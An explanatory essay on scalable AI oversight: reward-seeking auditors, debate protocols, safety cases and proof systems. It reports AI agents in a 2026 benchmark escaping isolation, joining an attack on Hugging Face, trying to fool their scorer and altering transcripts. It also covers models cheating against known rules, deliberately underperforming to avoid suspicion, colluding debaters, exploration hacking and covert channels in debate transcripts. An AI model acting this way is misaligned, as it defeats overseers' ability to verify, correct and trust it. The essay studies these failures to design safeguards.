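The experiments don't measure *B* because they don't vary it. They change what the grader and another party prefer, while nothing else of obvious value to the model depends on whether it writes a loop. An experiment on *B* would keep the reward fixed and vary the consequences of the answer. For example, researchers could teach one copy of an auditing model that a "no flaw" verdict gets the program deployed and another that it gets the program deleted. Any difference between their verdicts would suggest an interest in the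 outcome. Højmark and colleagues note that their method could apply to dispositions other than reward-seeking, though a model that recognized the planted beliefs might hide its preferences.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle what it pursues either. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model entering alignment training that responded to almost any mention of reward with long speculation about what others wanted it to think. It concludes that such reasoning can be interpreted in nearly any way, including on whether the model wants reward for its own sake. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so they may have taken some of these actions without stating a reason.

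Even a clear statement can be ambiguous, as in a case that Højmark and colleagues cite from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had obtained the correct answers without permission, and it submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. It may have given up a little reward to avoid losing all of it, or it may have been avoiding attention for some other reason.

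The rising gap also comes from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short. The team had to adjust its documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model might only mean that the model hadn't learned their content. The researchers also compared only the parties they thought to include. A model might defer to the grader over the developer while giving more weight to something nobody tested.

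### Agents that went after their scorer

An incident in July 2026 provides evidence from outside such experiments. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a specified software vulnerability to obtain a secret string, called the flag. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the transcripts on behalf of the evaluator METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

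Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags without using the vulnerability, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such scorer, and the calculated flags would have earned full marks. The agents acted on a false belief about their grader, which is reward-seeking in Højmark and colleagues' sense.

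The investigators had an AI classify why 100 of the agents joined the attack, allowing several motives for each:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

They didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. Still, the transcripts they quote are consistent with the overall pattern, and few of the motives have much to do with harming Hugging Face for its own sake.

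Some agents did things that a pure reward-seeker wouldn't. They risked ruining their own tasks by running experiments to give the others information. Many of them believed they had already lost, because their transcripts showed they had seen the flag too early. One still had a very large computing budget, but reasoned that its prospects were probably near zero and agreed to end its run. Another, which expected its calculated flag to pass, removed an experimental device just before submitting because it didn't want to risk its own task.

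These choices fit a model with a strong interest in its own reward and a small one in its peers' success. The agent acted on the small interest once it had almost no reward left to lose. Wijk and colleagues also mention a more mundane explanation, that the agents had been trained to collaborate and may have taken one another's messages as instructions. Either way, an AI that audits a program written by another copy of itself might lean towards reporting "no flaw". A protocol in which lying loses it almost no reward would give it no reason to resist.

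### Reading cheating rates

Tests of how often models cheat are easier to run than experiments on their beliefs. The UK's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule. It didn't prompt any model to cheat, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reviews the transcripts may miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions in hacking exercises and then took those actions anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the cheating in these two cases.

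METR also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Højmark and colleagues report that the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests, and that METR detected cheating in it more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

A cheating rate does not measure outside interest. A model may cheat out of a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without thinking about reward. A model that does think about reward may cheat rarely because it expects to get caught. A schemer that wants to stay in use has a strong reason to cheat less than either.

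Even a high rate doesn't rule out using a model as a rational prover. It suggests that the model breaks rules when that helps it score well, and a rational proof relies on the truth earning the highest score. Engineers should worry more about whether the model can tamper with the score itself. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes models that learned shortcuts in four test environments, including manipulating a score field that the environment left exposed. In some cases, the normal performance score held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common, so a developer watching only that score would have missed the problem.

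### From behaviour to a value of B

A test can put a lower limit on *B*. Suppose a model loses *d* units of reward for a false "no flaw" verdict. If it understands this penalty, knows about the flaw, and still says "no flaw", it must value that verdict at more than *d*.

An honest answer is harder to interpret. Suppose the model thinks there is a probability τ that it is in a test. In a test, a lie achieves nothing outside and leads the developers to retrain or withdraw the model, which the model regards as a loss of *V*. It then lies only if

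(1 − τ)*B* > *d* + τ*V*.

So honesty shows only that *B* is at most (*d* + τ*V*)/(1 − τ). If a model cares about nothing after the current episode, *V* is zero and the test gives a useful limit on *B*. For an influence-seeker or a schemer, *V* may be very large.

Suppose a model has *B* = 10 and *V* = 100, and a lie lowers its reward by half a unit. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that it is being tested, lying has an expected gain of 5 and an expected loss of 50.5, so it tells the truth. If it later puts the chance of a test at 1%, the expected gain is 9.9 and the expected loss is 1.5, so it lies. Its aims are the same in both cases. A developer who had seen only the first case could repeat it a thousand times without learning that *B* exceeds the reward gap.

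Measuring *B* in units of reward creates another difficulty, because *B* then depends on how much the model values reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that seeks reward to protect another goal has no reason to satisfy graders who can no longer affect that goal. If reward becomes worthless to such a model, *B* becomes infinite even though the goal hasn't changed. An estimate of *B* from training may therefore be useless for an audit that nobody scores.

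A model that wants reward for its own sake is also hard to predict in an unscored audit. Redwood Research suggests it may behave as if it were still in training, or act on its other motives instead. Engineers who rely on reward should therefore score the audits, or at least a random share of them, and the model has to believe that they do.

Even a pure reward-seeker can acquire an outside interest if someone else offers it reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that an adversary could win such models' help by promising them reward, because little is often enough to satisfy them. In the code audit, an attacker who wants the bank's program deployed might promise the AI a high score for saying "no flaw". If the AI believes the promise and cares about reward from that source, the promised score is its *B*. Testing the AI before the attacker made the offer wouldn't have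 revealed this interest.

### When the prover can reach its own reward

A rational prover that cares only about its reward can still defeat a rational proof by taking control of that reward. In Azar and Micali's model, the prover can only choose what to tell the verifier. A software agent may also be able to change the program that computes its score or the record that program reads. Redwood Research expects that a model that wanted its training reward would overwrite it if a bug allowed it to, even if its work still failed the tests.

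Suppose an attempt to tamper succeeds with probability *t* and yields a reward of *M*, while a failed attempt yields nothing. A prover that would earn *R\** by answering honestly prefers to tamper if

*tM* > *R\**.

In the protocol that pays 1/2 for a true "no" and never more than 1, a prover that can only fake a passing proof needs a better than even chance of success to gain by cheating. If it can write any number into the score, the budget *c* no longer limits its gain. If it writes *M* = 1,000, a one-in-2,000 chance of success gives tampering the same expected reward as honesty.

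The ExploitGym agents targeted the record as well as the scorer. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of them small tests. But a payment rule computed from the record of a conversation is unreliable if the agent can alter that record.

Once a prover has seized control of its reward, it earns the same amount whatever the verdict. The reward gap is then zero, so even a slight interest in something other than reward can determine the answer.

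Redwood Research proposes to weaken the incentive to seize reward by giving such models most of it as long as they appear to cooperate. This conflicts with rewarding the AI for telling the truth. If the AI gets nearly the full reward whatever it says about the program, it has less reason to tamper with the scoring system but also loses less by lying. The engineers would have to make the generous reward depend on leaving the scoring system alone, and keep a separate reward that depends on the verdict.

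They can also limit what a model can do in a single episode. Redwood Research argues that a model is unlikely to seize power for the sake of reward if the episode ends after a few actions, whereas a long deployment under one shared reward gives it time to do so. Short audits with separate rewards therefore suit a reward-seeking prover better than one long assignment to keep a company's software secure. Separate instances may still cooperate, as the agents in July did, or a capable model may conclude that controlling the people who set its reward is more reliable than pleasing them.

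## Debate and the aims of its two provers

Engineers who can't measure an auditing AI's outside interest can have a second AI compete against it. In *debate*, as Irving and colleagues proposed it, two AIs each state an answer to a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks a winner. Each AI tries to maximize its chance of winning, so the game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one AI's gain is the other's loss.

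In one example, the first AI recommends Alaska for a holiday and the second recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows only one line of argument of a vast number of possible ones. But if both sides always make their strongest move, that line is good evidence of how the others would go, just as one game of Go between professionals is evidence of who plays better.

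The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Even if that is true, a lie will stand unless the other AI aims to refute it.

### One guarantee, read in two ways

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define what a debate has to guarantee. One prover, here called Alice, argues for "yes", and the other, Bob, argues for "no". In their main protocol for human judges, the guarantee has two halves:

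- If the true answer is yes, Alice has a strategy that makes the verifier accept with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does.
- If the true answer is no, Bob has a strategy that keeps the probability of acceptance to at most 2/5, whatever Alice does.

As in classical proofs, repetition makes errors rarer. The debater on the wrong side is a fully adversarial prover and may have unlimited computing power, but the debater on the right side has to play its prescribed strategy or one that does at least as well.

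An argument that debate leads to a correct verdict can either assume that one of the two AIs is truthful or rely on the reward. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's game-theoretic version, the debaters are Alice, whose payoff is the probability that the verifier accepts, and Bob, whose payoff is the probability that it doesn't. Suppose the true answer is yes. Alice can guarantee herself at least 3/5 by playing the prescribed strategy, so she must get at least that much in any equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing only its own strategy. Since accepting is the correct verdict in this case, the verifier is right with probability at least 3/5. If the true answer is no, the same reasoning applies to Bob.

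This argument requires only that the debater defending the truth wants to win. The verifier doesn't know which debater that is, so it normally has to assume that both want to win.

### When the critic would rather lose

Suppose the program in the code audit has a flaw. A defender argues that it has none, and a critic, which knows where the flaw is, argues that it has one. The critic can show the judge the flaw, or complain about a harmless oddity and lose. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. A debater with an outside interest also gains *B* if the engineers conclude "no flaw". Each cell below gives the critic's utility first and the defender's second.

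| What the critic does | Verdict | Neither has a stake | Only the defender has a stake | Both have a stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the flaw | Flaw | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Complains about an oddity | No flaw | 0, 1 | 0, 1 + *B* | *B*, 1 + *B* |

If only the defender has a stake, the size of *B* doesn't matter. However much the defender wants the false verdict, the critic earns 1 by showing the flaw and nothing by hiding it. This gives debate an advantage over a rational proof with a single prover, where an interest larger than the budget determines the answer on every input.

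If both debaters have a stake in the lie succeeding and *B* is above 1, the critic prefers to lose. The debaters' utilities then add up to 1 + 2*B* when the lie succeeds and to 1 when it fails, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the judge can't rely on the critic to oppose the lie. To the judge, the critic just seems to have had a weak case.

Irving and colleagues let both debaters give the same answer, so that neither has to lie. This reduces the interest they need in a lie to agree on it. If both say "no flaw" and each is equally likely to win, each expects 1/2 + *B*. A debater that showed the flaw instead would get 1, so neither gains by showing it if their interest *B* is above 1/2.

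Two debaters that care only about their own reward have nothing to gain by colluding, because their rewards always sum to 1. That changes if a debater also cares about its opponent's reward, which could happen when one model plays both roles. If the critic values each unit of the defender's reward at *w* units of its own, hiding the flaw is worth *w* to it and showing the flaw is worth 1. It therefore gains only 1 − *w* by showing the flaw, which is zero when *w* = 1. Some agents in the ExploitGym incident seemed to put a small weight on their peers' success.

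Irving and colleagues describe another way the game could stop being zero-sum. A strong enough debater could hack the debate software so that both debaters win forever. They answer that its opponent could win by reporting the attempt. But if the opponent cares about later debates, reporting would mean giving up an endless run of wins for a single one.

### Cross-examination, step by step

The simplest protocol in Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's paper applies when human judgement is consistent, so that the same question always gets the same answer:

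1. Alice writes out the entire computation that leads to her answer.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier parts of the record that the step depends on.
3. The verifier reads only those parts and checks the step. Alice wins if it is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

If Alice's answer is right, she can write a record in which every step passes. If it is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from the parts it depends on, and Bob can find it by doing the computation himself. The verifier checks only the step that Bob names, so a review with a million steps takes at most one human judgement. But if Bob wants the false answer to be accepted, he only has to name a sound step.

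*Cross-examination* means that the parties may also question separate copies of each debater, which can't communicate. With a language model, this is as easy as deleting the earlier messages from its context. The copies matter in the protocol for human judgement that varies from one person to the next, which works as follows:

1. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would answer yes.
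2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, using copies that don't know the other's number. The fractional part of the sum decides whether the record continues with a yes or a no. If either number is truly random, so is the result.
3. Bob may stop the debate at any step and dispute Alice's probability.
4. The verifier puts the disputed question to many raters. Alice wins if the share who answer yes is close enough to her figure.

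In the paper's example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study, giving a probability of 3/4 that a person would see a clear flaw in its methods. Bob objects, and Alice wins if about three quarters of the raters see the flaw.

The number of ratings depends on a sensitivity *K* and doesn't grow with the length of the review. *K* limits how far the final probability can move for a given error in the individual probabilities. The verifier draws 192*d*² ln 100 samples, where *d* is 150*K*. With *K* = 1, that is about 20 million ratings for one dispute, so engineers can use the theorem to see how the number of ratings scales, but not as a procedure for running an audit.

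Human raters settle disputes only in training. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose running the debate without human feedback once the trained models are in use, and trusting Alice's output as long as Bob doesn't object. Bob can then let a false "no flaw" answer stand by staying silent, and may get no reward for objecting. An interest in the outcome that was too small to matter in training might then be enough to keep Bob silent.

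### Truthful and equally able?

Critics of debate, including Guan and colleagues, object that it needs one truthful AI. Another worry is that the honest debater may be unable to expose a much more capable liar.

The defenders have a good answer on ability, at least where ability means computing power. The original theory gave both debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that this left open whether an honest model would have to search through every possible solution to win, and whether the liar has an advantage when computing power is limited. In their protocol, the honest side needs little more time than it takes to solve the problem, and it wins even if the liar has unlimited computing power.

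They still require the honest debater to predict very accurately how people would answer any question that comes up, and they concede that this may overestimate what AI systems can do. The debater must also write out an argument that people could check in full if they had the time.

Defenders of debate reply that they don't assume the debaters are truthful. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras expect debaters to say whatever helps them win, and the rules are meant to make the truth win. This answers the objection if the AIs are rational provers, but not if they share a hidden goal, because then neither may want to win with the truth. Guan and colleagues propose a protocol that uses a single prover and doesn't require trusting it.

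### Arguments that neither debater can refute

Writing out every step of a long argument takes a lot of work, so earlier forms of debate were recursive. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, Bob picks one to dispute, she splits that one, and so on until a person can judge what is left. This fails if Alice hides her error where nobody can find it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with prime numbers. A quick test shows that the product of two huge secret primes isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which, so he loses even though he wants to win. Researchers call this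 an *obfuscated argument*.

The larger team's protocol, first posted in 2025, changes what Bob has to do:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob states how likely he thinks "yes" is.
2. Alice splits the claim into *q* subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the original claim was too high, too low or about right, and picks a subclaim to examine next.
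4. They repeat this for *d* rounds. In the last one, human judgement settles the remaining claim.

In each round Alice receives

ρ^(−*k*) · *a* · (*z* − *p*),

and Bob loses the same amount. Here *p* is Bob's probability for the claim under discussion. *a* is 1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. *z* is 1 or 0, depending on whether the claim holds when its subclaims are drawn at random from Bob's own probabilities, or, in the last round, on the human verdict. *k* counts down to zero, so the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches a draw from Bob's first estimate.

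Bob no longer has to find the error. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice then can't pick a subclaim where he is predictably wrong, so on average she earns nothing from the argument.

The number ρ measures how fragile an argument is. An argument is *ρ-stable* if the conclusion is in doubt by at most ρε when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of error. If two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most do has ρ = 4. An argument in which all *q* subclaims must hold has ρ = *q*. The claim that a program has no flaw is an example if the engineers split the program into modules, because one bad module makes the claim false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a programmer defend code with broad test coverage, so that the case doesn't depend on any single test. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an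 error in the original definition of stability that had undermined the main theorem.

Unstable arguments make the protocol less useful, because Alice may fail to earn the reward for a true answer if she has no stable argument for it. But a dishonest Alice can't exploit them, because Bob can still keep her reward low when she lies. To do so, he needs more computing power than she has, by a factor that includes *q* · 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims. This term is 128 for two subclaims and more than ten billion for ten.

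### What prover-estimator debate pays for honesty

This protocol is closer to a rational proof than cross-examination is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the payments lead Alice to answer almost all questions correctly in equilibrium, but not that the judge can tell who is right about a given question. In this equilibrium, Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds as well as he can. The reward gap matters again because the result depends on the payments.

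An honest Alice with a stable argument earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1). If she is right about only a fraction *g* of questions, a good enough Bob can limit her average reward to *g*/ρ^(*d*+1) plus a small error. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5 rounds of splitting, honesty gains her 1/4,096 of a unit, while the final round alone can give her up to one unit. An outside incentive to lie equal to 0.03% of that final-round reward may be enough to make her do so. Plain recursive debate with ten subclaims per round would give honesty an even smaller advantage, about 1/100,000.

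Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers use Alice's average reward to judge whether training has worked. This measure should reveal a prover that lies often. But if she lies about one question in a thousand, the guaranteed drop in her average is about a four-millionth of a unit, which is too small to measure.

Bob's incentive to object is just as weak. If he shares Alice's interest in a false "no flaw", he can declare all her claims certain, and she can call each estimate about right. All later payments are then zero, so he loses only her starting reward of 1/4,096. Alice gives up more if she knows where the flaw is, because she could have won a full unit by exposing his estimate as wrong. If neither knows, she has nothing to expose. Her average reward looks the same as it would if training had succeeded.

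### Turning the assumptions into claims

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what a developer would have to show in order to rely on debate. Their system is a research agent inside an AI company, and the danger is that it sabotages the research. The developer has to defend four claims:

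1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best equilibrium strategies available to them.
2. In such an equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Its error rate stays low after deployment.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Motive matters to the first claim, though the claim may fail even with willing debaters. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to point out lies, and then one starts lying again and wins. Buhl and colleagues worry most about a model that deliberately underperforms. In *exploration hacking*, a model never tries certain arguments that would earn a high reward, so that training can't reinforce them. A critic that aims to get flawed programs deployed might never show the judge a flaw.

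Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward. They say nobody knows how to get one, but they suggest some ideas. A developer could take many samples from a weaker, trusted model and check whether the best of them beat what the debater found. The developer could also freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, they count that as evidence that she hadn't been holding back. They prefer this approach to looking for schemers because reward, unlike scheming, is well defined.

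The second claim relies on a debate protocol that withstands obfuscated arguments and on human judgements without large systematic errors. A model would usually stand in for the human judges, and it might collude with the debaters by misreporting the judges' views. The judge model doesn't have to be very capable, so the developer could try to show with tests that it is unable to scheme. That seems easier than showing that a highly capable debater would not scheme.

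The third claim depends on continuing to train the system during deployment, with debates still used to score its answers and actions. This avoids the problem of an audit with no reward attached.

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be, and count how many the agent would need for sabotage. The agent works in an isolated data centre for about twelve hours and sends out a research paper, and then the developers reset everything. They hold several debates about the paper and use it only if it survives all of them. If the agent takes 2,000 actions and one in a thousand is bad, the developers should expect two bad actions, which is tolerable if sabotage takes twenty. Bad actions could still add up across runs if separate copies coordinate, and Buhl and colleagues note that copies of one system might do so without exchanging messages,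 because they reason alike.

Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to settings where single errors do little damage, so it wouldn't cover an audit of a bank's login code. Even in those settings, they don't think current techniques make the argument strong.

### Aims that cost no reward

An exploration guarantee would show that a model isn't giving up reward. It wouldn't detect an aim that the model can serve while collecting all of it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study debaters with such aims. A debater's utility in their model is

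*U* = Φ + λΨ,

where Φ measures success at the task, such as winning the debate, Ψ measures how well the interaction serves a hidden aim, and λ is the weight of that aim. The sum looks like *R* + *B*, but *B* depends on the conclusion that the verifier adopts, while Ψ can depend on anything in the transcript.

Suppose two AIs debate whether an unsafe bridge is safe. The one arguing that it is unsafe also wants people to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can make only true statements and win a correct verdict with evidence that also points to poor maintenance.

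The code audit leaves an AI the same kind of freedom. If a program fails on many inputs, an AI that reports a flaw can choose which failures to show. It might show only failures in the company's own encryption code, so that the engineers replace that code with an outside library that the AI knows how to break.

Holland and colleagues prove their results for cross-examination with variable human judgement. Alice has a secret yes-or-no fact to disclose. She estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small amount *h* if the fact is true and subtracts it if it is false. (The paper calls this amount Δ, but it is unrelated to the reward gap.) Bob is honest and objects whenever her figure is too far from his own estimate.

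If *h* is below 1/(16*d*), Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability the computation itself would give. Each shifted probability slightly changes how often "yes" appears in the record. These changes accumulate, so over *T* rounds the information in the transcript about the secret grows at least in proportion to *h*²*T*, until little uncertainty remains. This information includes whatever a reader could infer from the transcript, whether or not anyone notices it.

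This channel is slow. With *K* = 1, the largest safe shift is about 0.04 percentage points, and if each step is close to a coin toss, Alice needs around two million steps to disclose one fact. The choice of which true things to mention can convey much more information, though Holland and colleagues have no comparable theorem for ordinary language.

A large reward gap doesn't help, because it deters only wrong answers, and here the answer is right. If two strategies win equally often, Φ is the same for both, and any positive λ is enough to determine which one the prover chooses. Increasing the reward doesn't break the tie. Training doesn't help either, because it neither reinforces nor discourages a habit that has no effect on the reward. Rational soundness permits this behavior because the verifier still reaches the correct answer.

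Holland and colleagues propose to let Bob challenge a pattern in Alice's probabilities as well as a single probability. He may object that her probabilities over the last *W* rounds are shifted in one direction, and the verifier then checks them all. Random errors partly cancel over many rounds while a steady shift doesn't, so this check can catch shifts of 1/(*d*√*W*) or more. An Alice who shifts her probabilities by that much wins with probability at most 1/150, while an honest Alice with a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5.

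To catch a shift of 1/(16*d*), the verifier needs *W* = 256 and about 560 times as many human ratings as for a single disputed step. Smaller shifts still go undetected. A shift that changes direction in a prearranged pattern might too, since it would average to zero over the window but remain readable to anyone who knew the pattern. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied.

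Buhl and colleagues had noticed the same gap, noting that a debate about whether a paper contains untrue claims may miss claims that are true but misleading. *Unexploitable search*, a 2025 post by Pfau and Irving, describes the general problem. If many solutions satisfy a reward, a misaligned AI can choose among them for its own purposes, and the effects can build up over time. Pfau and Irving propose another zero-sum game, in which the AIs do not exploit that freedom at equilibrium. This again depends on an opponent that would rather win than share the hidden aim.

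## Protocols that hold whatever the prover wants

Every version of debate needs at least one AI that would rather win than let a false claim stand. Classical proofs work with a single prover and stay sound whatever it wants. Engineers can use them as they are for AI oversight when someone can write out the computation in full, but not when the computation relies on human judgment along the way.

### Why an oracle breaks classical proofs

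In the classical method for checking a long computation, the verifier first rewrites it as arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). The result is a polynomial, which the verifier can also evaluate at other numbers, such as *x* = 3 and *y* = 5. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so if a prover misstates the polynomial, its version will almost certainly give the wrong value at a random point.

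Suppose one step asks a security reviewer whether a program's behaviour is acceptable. She can answer a question encoded in zeros and ones, but nobody can say what she would answer if the first digit were 3, so the random test cannot be used on this step.

A proof system *relativizes* if its guarantees hold for every oracle the computation might consult. Unlike the classical theorems for long computations, debate relativizes, because the debaters narrow their dispute to one ordinary question that the reviewer can answer. Guan and colleagues note that researchers consider this property essential for AI safety, since nobody knows what abilities future AI may have.

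No protocol can solve this for every computation. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) studies the random oracle model (ROM), in which an oracle gives each question a random but fixed answer. It proves that for any running time *t*, there are computations that no verifier can check with a number of oracle questions that grows more slowly than *t*. This holds even if the prover and verifier exchange many rounds of messages, and even if the protocol only has to be sound against provers with limited computing power.

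Suppose, for example, that a program is acceptable only if the reviewer would approve each of a million behaviours, and she would object to exactly one. A cheating prover can act just as an honest prover would if she approved of every behaviour. The verifier can detect the difference only if it asks her about the bad one. If it asks 1,000 questions without knowing where to look, it has a one in a thousand chance of finding that behaviour. A verifier that accepts good programs will therefore accept this bad one almost as often. Barbara and colleagues build on earlier proofs that use the same idea, with pairs of oracles that differ in a randomly chosen place.

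### Computations that tolerate a few wrong answers

In that example, a single answer decides the outcome. In July 2026, Chen, Kalai and Xi showed that one prover is enough if the computation is *robust*, meaning that a small share of wrong oracle answers can't change its output.

Guan and colleagues define robustness for a computation that consults the oracle *q* times. The computation can be run with any list of *q* answers in place of the oracle. An entry in the list is wrong if it differs from the oracle's answer to the question asked at that point in the run. The computation is *ε-robust* on its input if every list with at most ε*q* wrong entries leads to the correct output. The definition uses the questions from that run because changing one answer can change later questions.

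Robustness lets the verifier rely on spot checks. The prover supplies all *q* answers and proves that they lead to the output it claims. That statement no longer involves an oracle, so a classical proof can establish it. If the output is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong. The verifier picks *t* answers at random and puts those questions to the oracle itself. It misses every wrong answer with probability at most

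(1 − ε)^*t* ≤ e^(−ε*t*),

so a number of checks proportional to 1/ε is enough.

With a million judgments and ε = 1%, a prover has to falsify more than 10,000 of them to change the output. If the verifier checks 180, it has about a 16% chance of missing all the false ones. With 1,375 checks, that chance falls below one in a million. The same numbers of checks would be enough for a billion judgments.

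Chen, Kalai and Xi argue that it is natural to expect robustness when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and an output that a few mistakes could reverse wouldn't mean much. They suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust, but leave a formal treatment to future work.

Simple repetition doesn't make the million approvals reliable, however. It protects against random errors, but a dishonest prover can concentrate its errors on one behaviour. If eleven reviewers judge each behaviour and the majority decides, the prover can hide the one bad behaviour by falsifying six of the eleven million answers, an even smaller share than one in a million.

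The code audit's "no flaw" is therefore about the least robust conclusion possible. Engineers can get more protection for a coarser claim, such as "the reviewer would object to fewer than 5% of these behaviours". If the true figure is 8%, a prover has to falsify about 3% of the answers to make the claim look true, and 60 checks will catch at least one false answer five times in six. If the true figure is 5.1%, the prover has to falsify only 0.1%, and 60 checks will miss this 94% of the time. The engineers can't know in advance which case they are in, so if 60 checks find no false answers, they should conclude only that the true figure is probably below 8%.

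### Holding the prover to one list

A list of a million answers is too long for the verifier to read, so the verifier has to ask the prover for the entries it wants to check. A dishonest prover could then give the correct entry each time and still keep its false output. To prevent this, the verifier has to make the prover commit to one complete list before revealing which entries it will check.

Chen, Kalai and Xi give a method that works even against provers with unlimited computing power. It uses an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier reads a few entries of a list and rejects if the list is far from every list that would give the claimed output. The verifier asks the prover for those entries, sends the questions to the oracle, and uses a classical proof to confirm that the computation would send those questions to the oracle.

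This becomes harder if some questions depend on earlier answers, as when a reviewer follows up on something odd. Chen, Kalai and Xi then sort the questions into *d* levels, and the prover sends a checksum for each level at the start, because otherwise it could justify the entries it sends with several slightly different lists. The verifier asks the oracle roughly *d*/ε questions, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its running time grows roughly as *d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*), where ℓ is the number of oracle answers, *D* is the length of the longest chain of steps and *n* is the length of the input. If ℓ is a million and ε is 1%, εℓ is 10,000, so checking a large computation still takes a lot of computation even though it takes few human judgments.

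Cryptography makes the verifier faster. The prover uses a *hash tree* to condense its list into a short fingerprint, which it sends to the verifier. It then gives a short cryptographic proof that the list behind the fingerprint leads to the claimed output, and reveals 2/ε randomly chosen entries (200 if ε = 1%). The verifier's running time no longer depends on the size of the computation, apart from logarithmic factors. But a prover that could find two lists with the same fingerprint could cheat.

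Chen, Kalai and Xi also describe a protocol that needs only one oracle question and no robustness. It requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial *O*, so that the earlier random test works again. The prover commits to a polynomial *G* that encodes all the questions and a polynomial *F* that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point *u* and checks that *F*(*u*) = *O*(*G*(*u*)). If even one of a million answers is false, the two sides are different polynomials and will almost certainly disagree at *u*.

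A standard construction turns any database into such an oracle, but nobody knows how to do this for human judgment. Even for a database, the value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so computing that one value takes a lot of work.

### Rewinding the model

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues found a way to tie the prover to one list without checksums or cryptography. Their method relies on the prover being a computer program, whose state the engineers can save and later restore if they run the model themselves.

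The protocol, which they call a *rewindable interactive proof*, works roughly as follows:

1. The model carries out the computation and encodes the full record, including every oracle answer, with an error-correcting code. The code makes any two different records differ in a large share of their entries. The model doesn't send the result.
2. The verifier saves the model's state, asks for one entry, restores the state and asks for another. It uses the entries to check that the record leads to the claimed output.
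3. The verifier picks (ln 6)/ε oracle answers at random, recovers each answer and its question from the encoded record, and puts the question to the oracle.
4. The verifier accepts if every check passes.

After a rewind, the model has no record of the verifier's other questions, so its reply can depend only on the saved state and the current question. Its replies to all possible questions therefore form a fixed list, even if the model is lying and never wrote a list down. The model gains nothing by making up replies on demand, because those replies are fixed too.

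The verifier can accept a false output in three ways: an invalid record passes the check, the verifier recovers an entry incorrectly, or the spot checks miss every false answer. Guan and colleagues limit these probabilities to 1/12, 1/12 and 1/6, so the total is at most 1/3. Running the protocol 26 times from the original state reduces the total to less than one in a trillion. Once the verifier has studied the computation's description, its work per run depends almost entirely on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε. An honest model needs time proportional to the size of the computation, plus a term for the spot checks.

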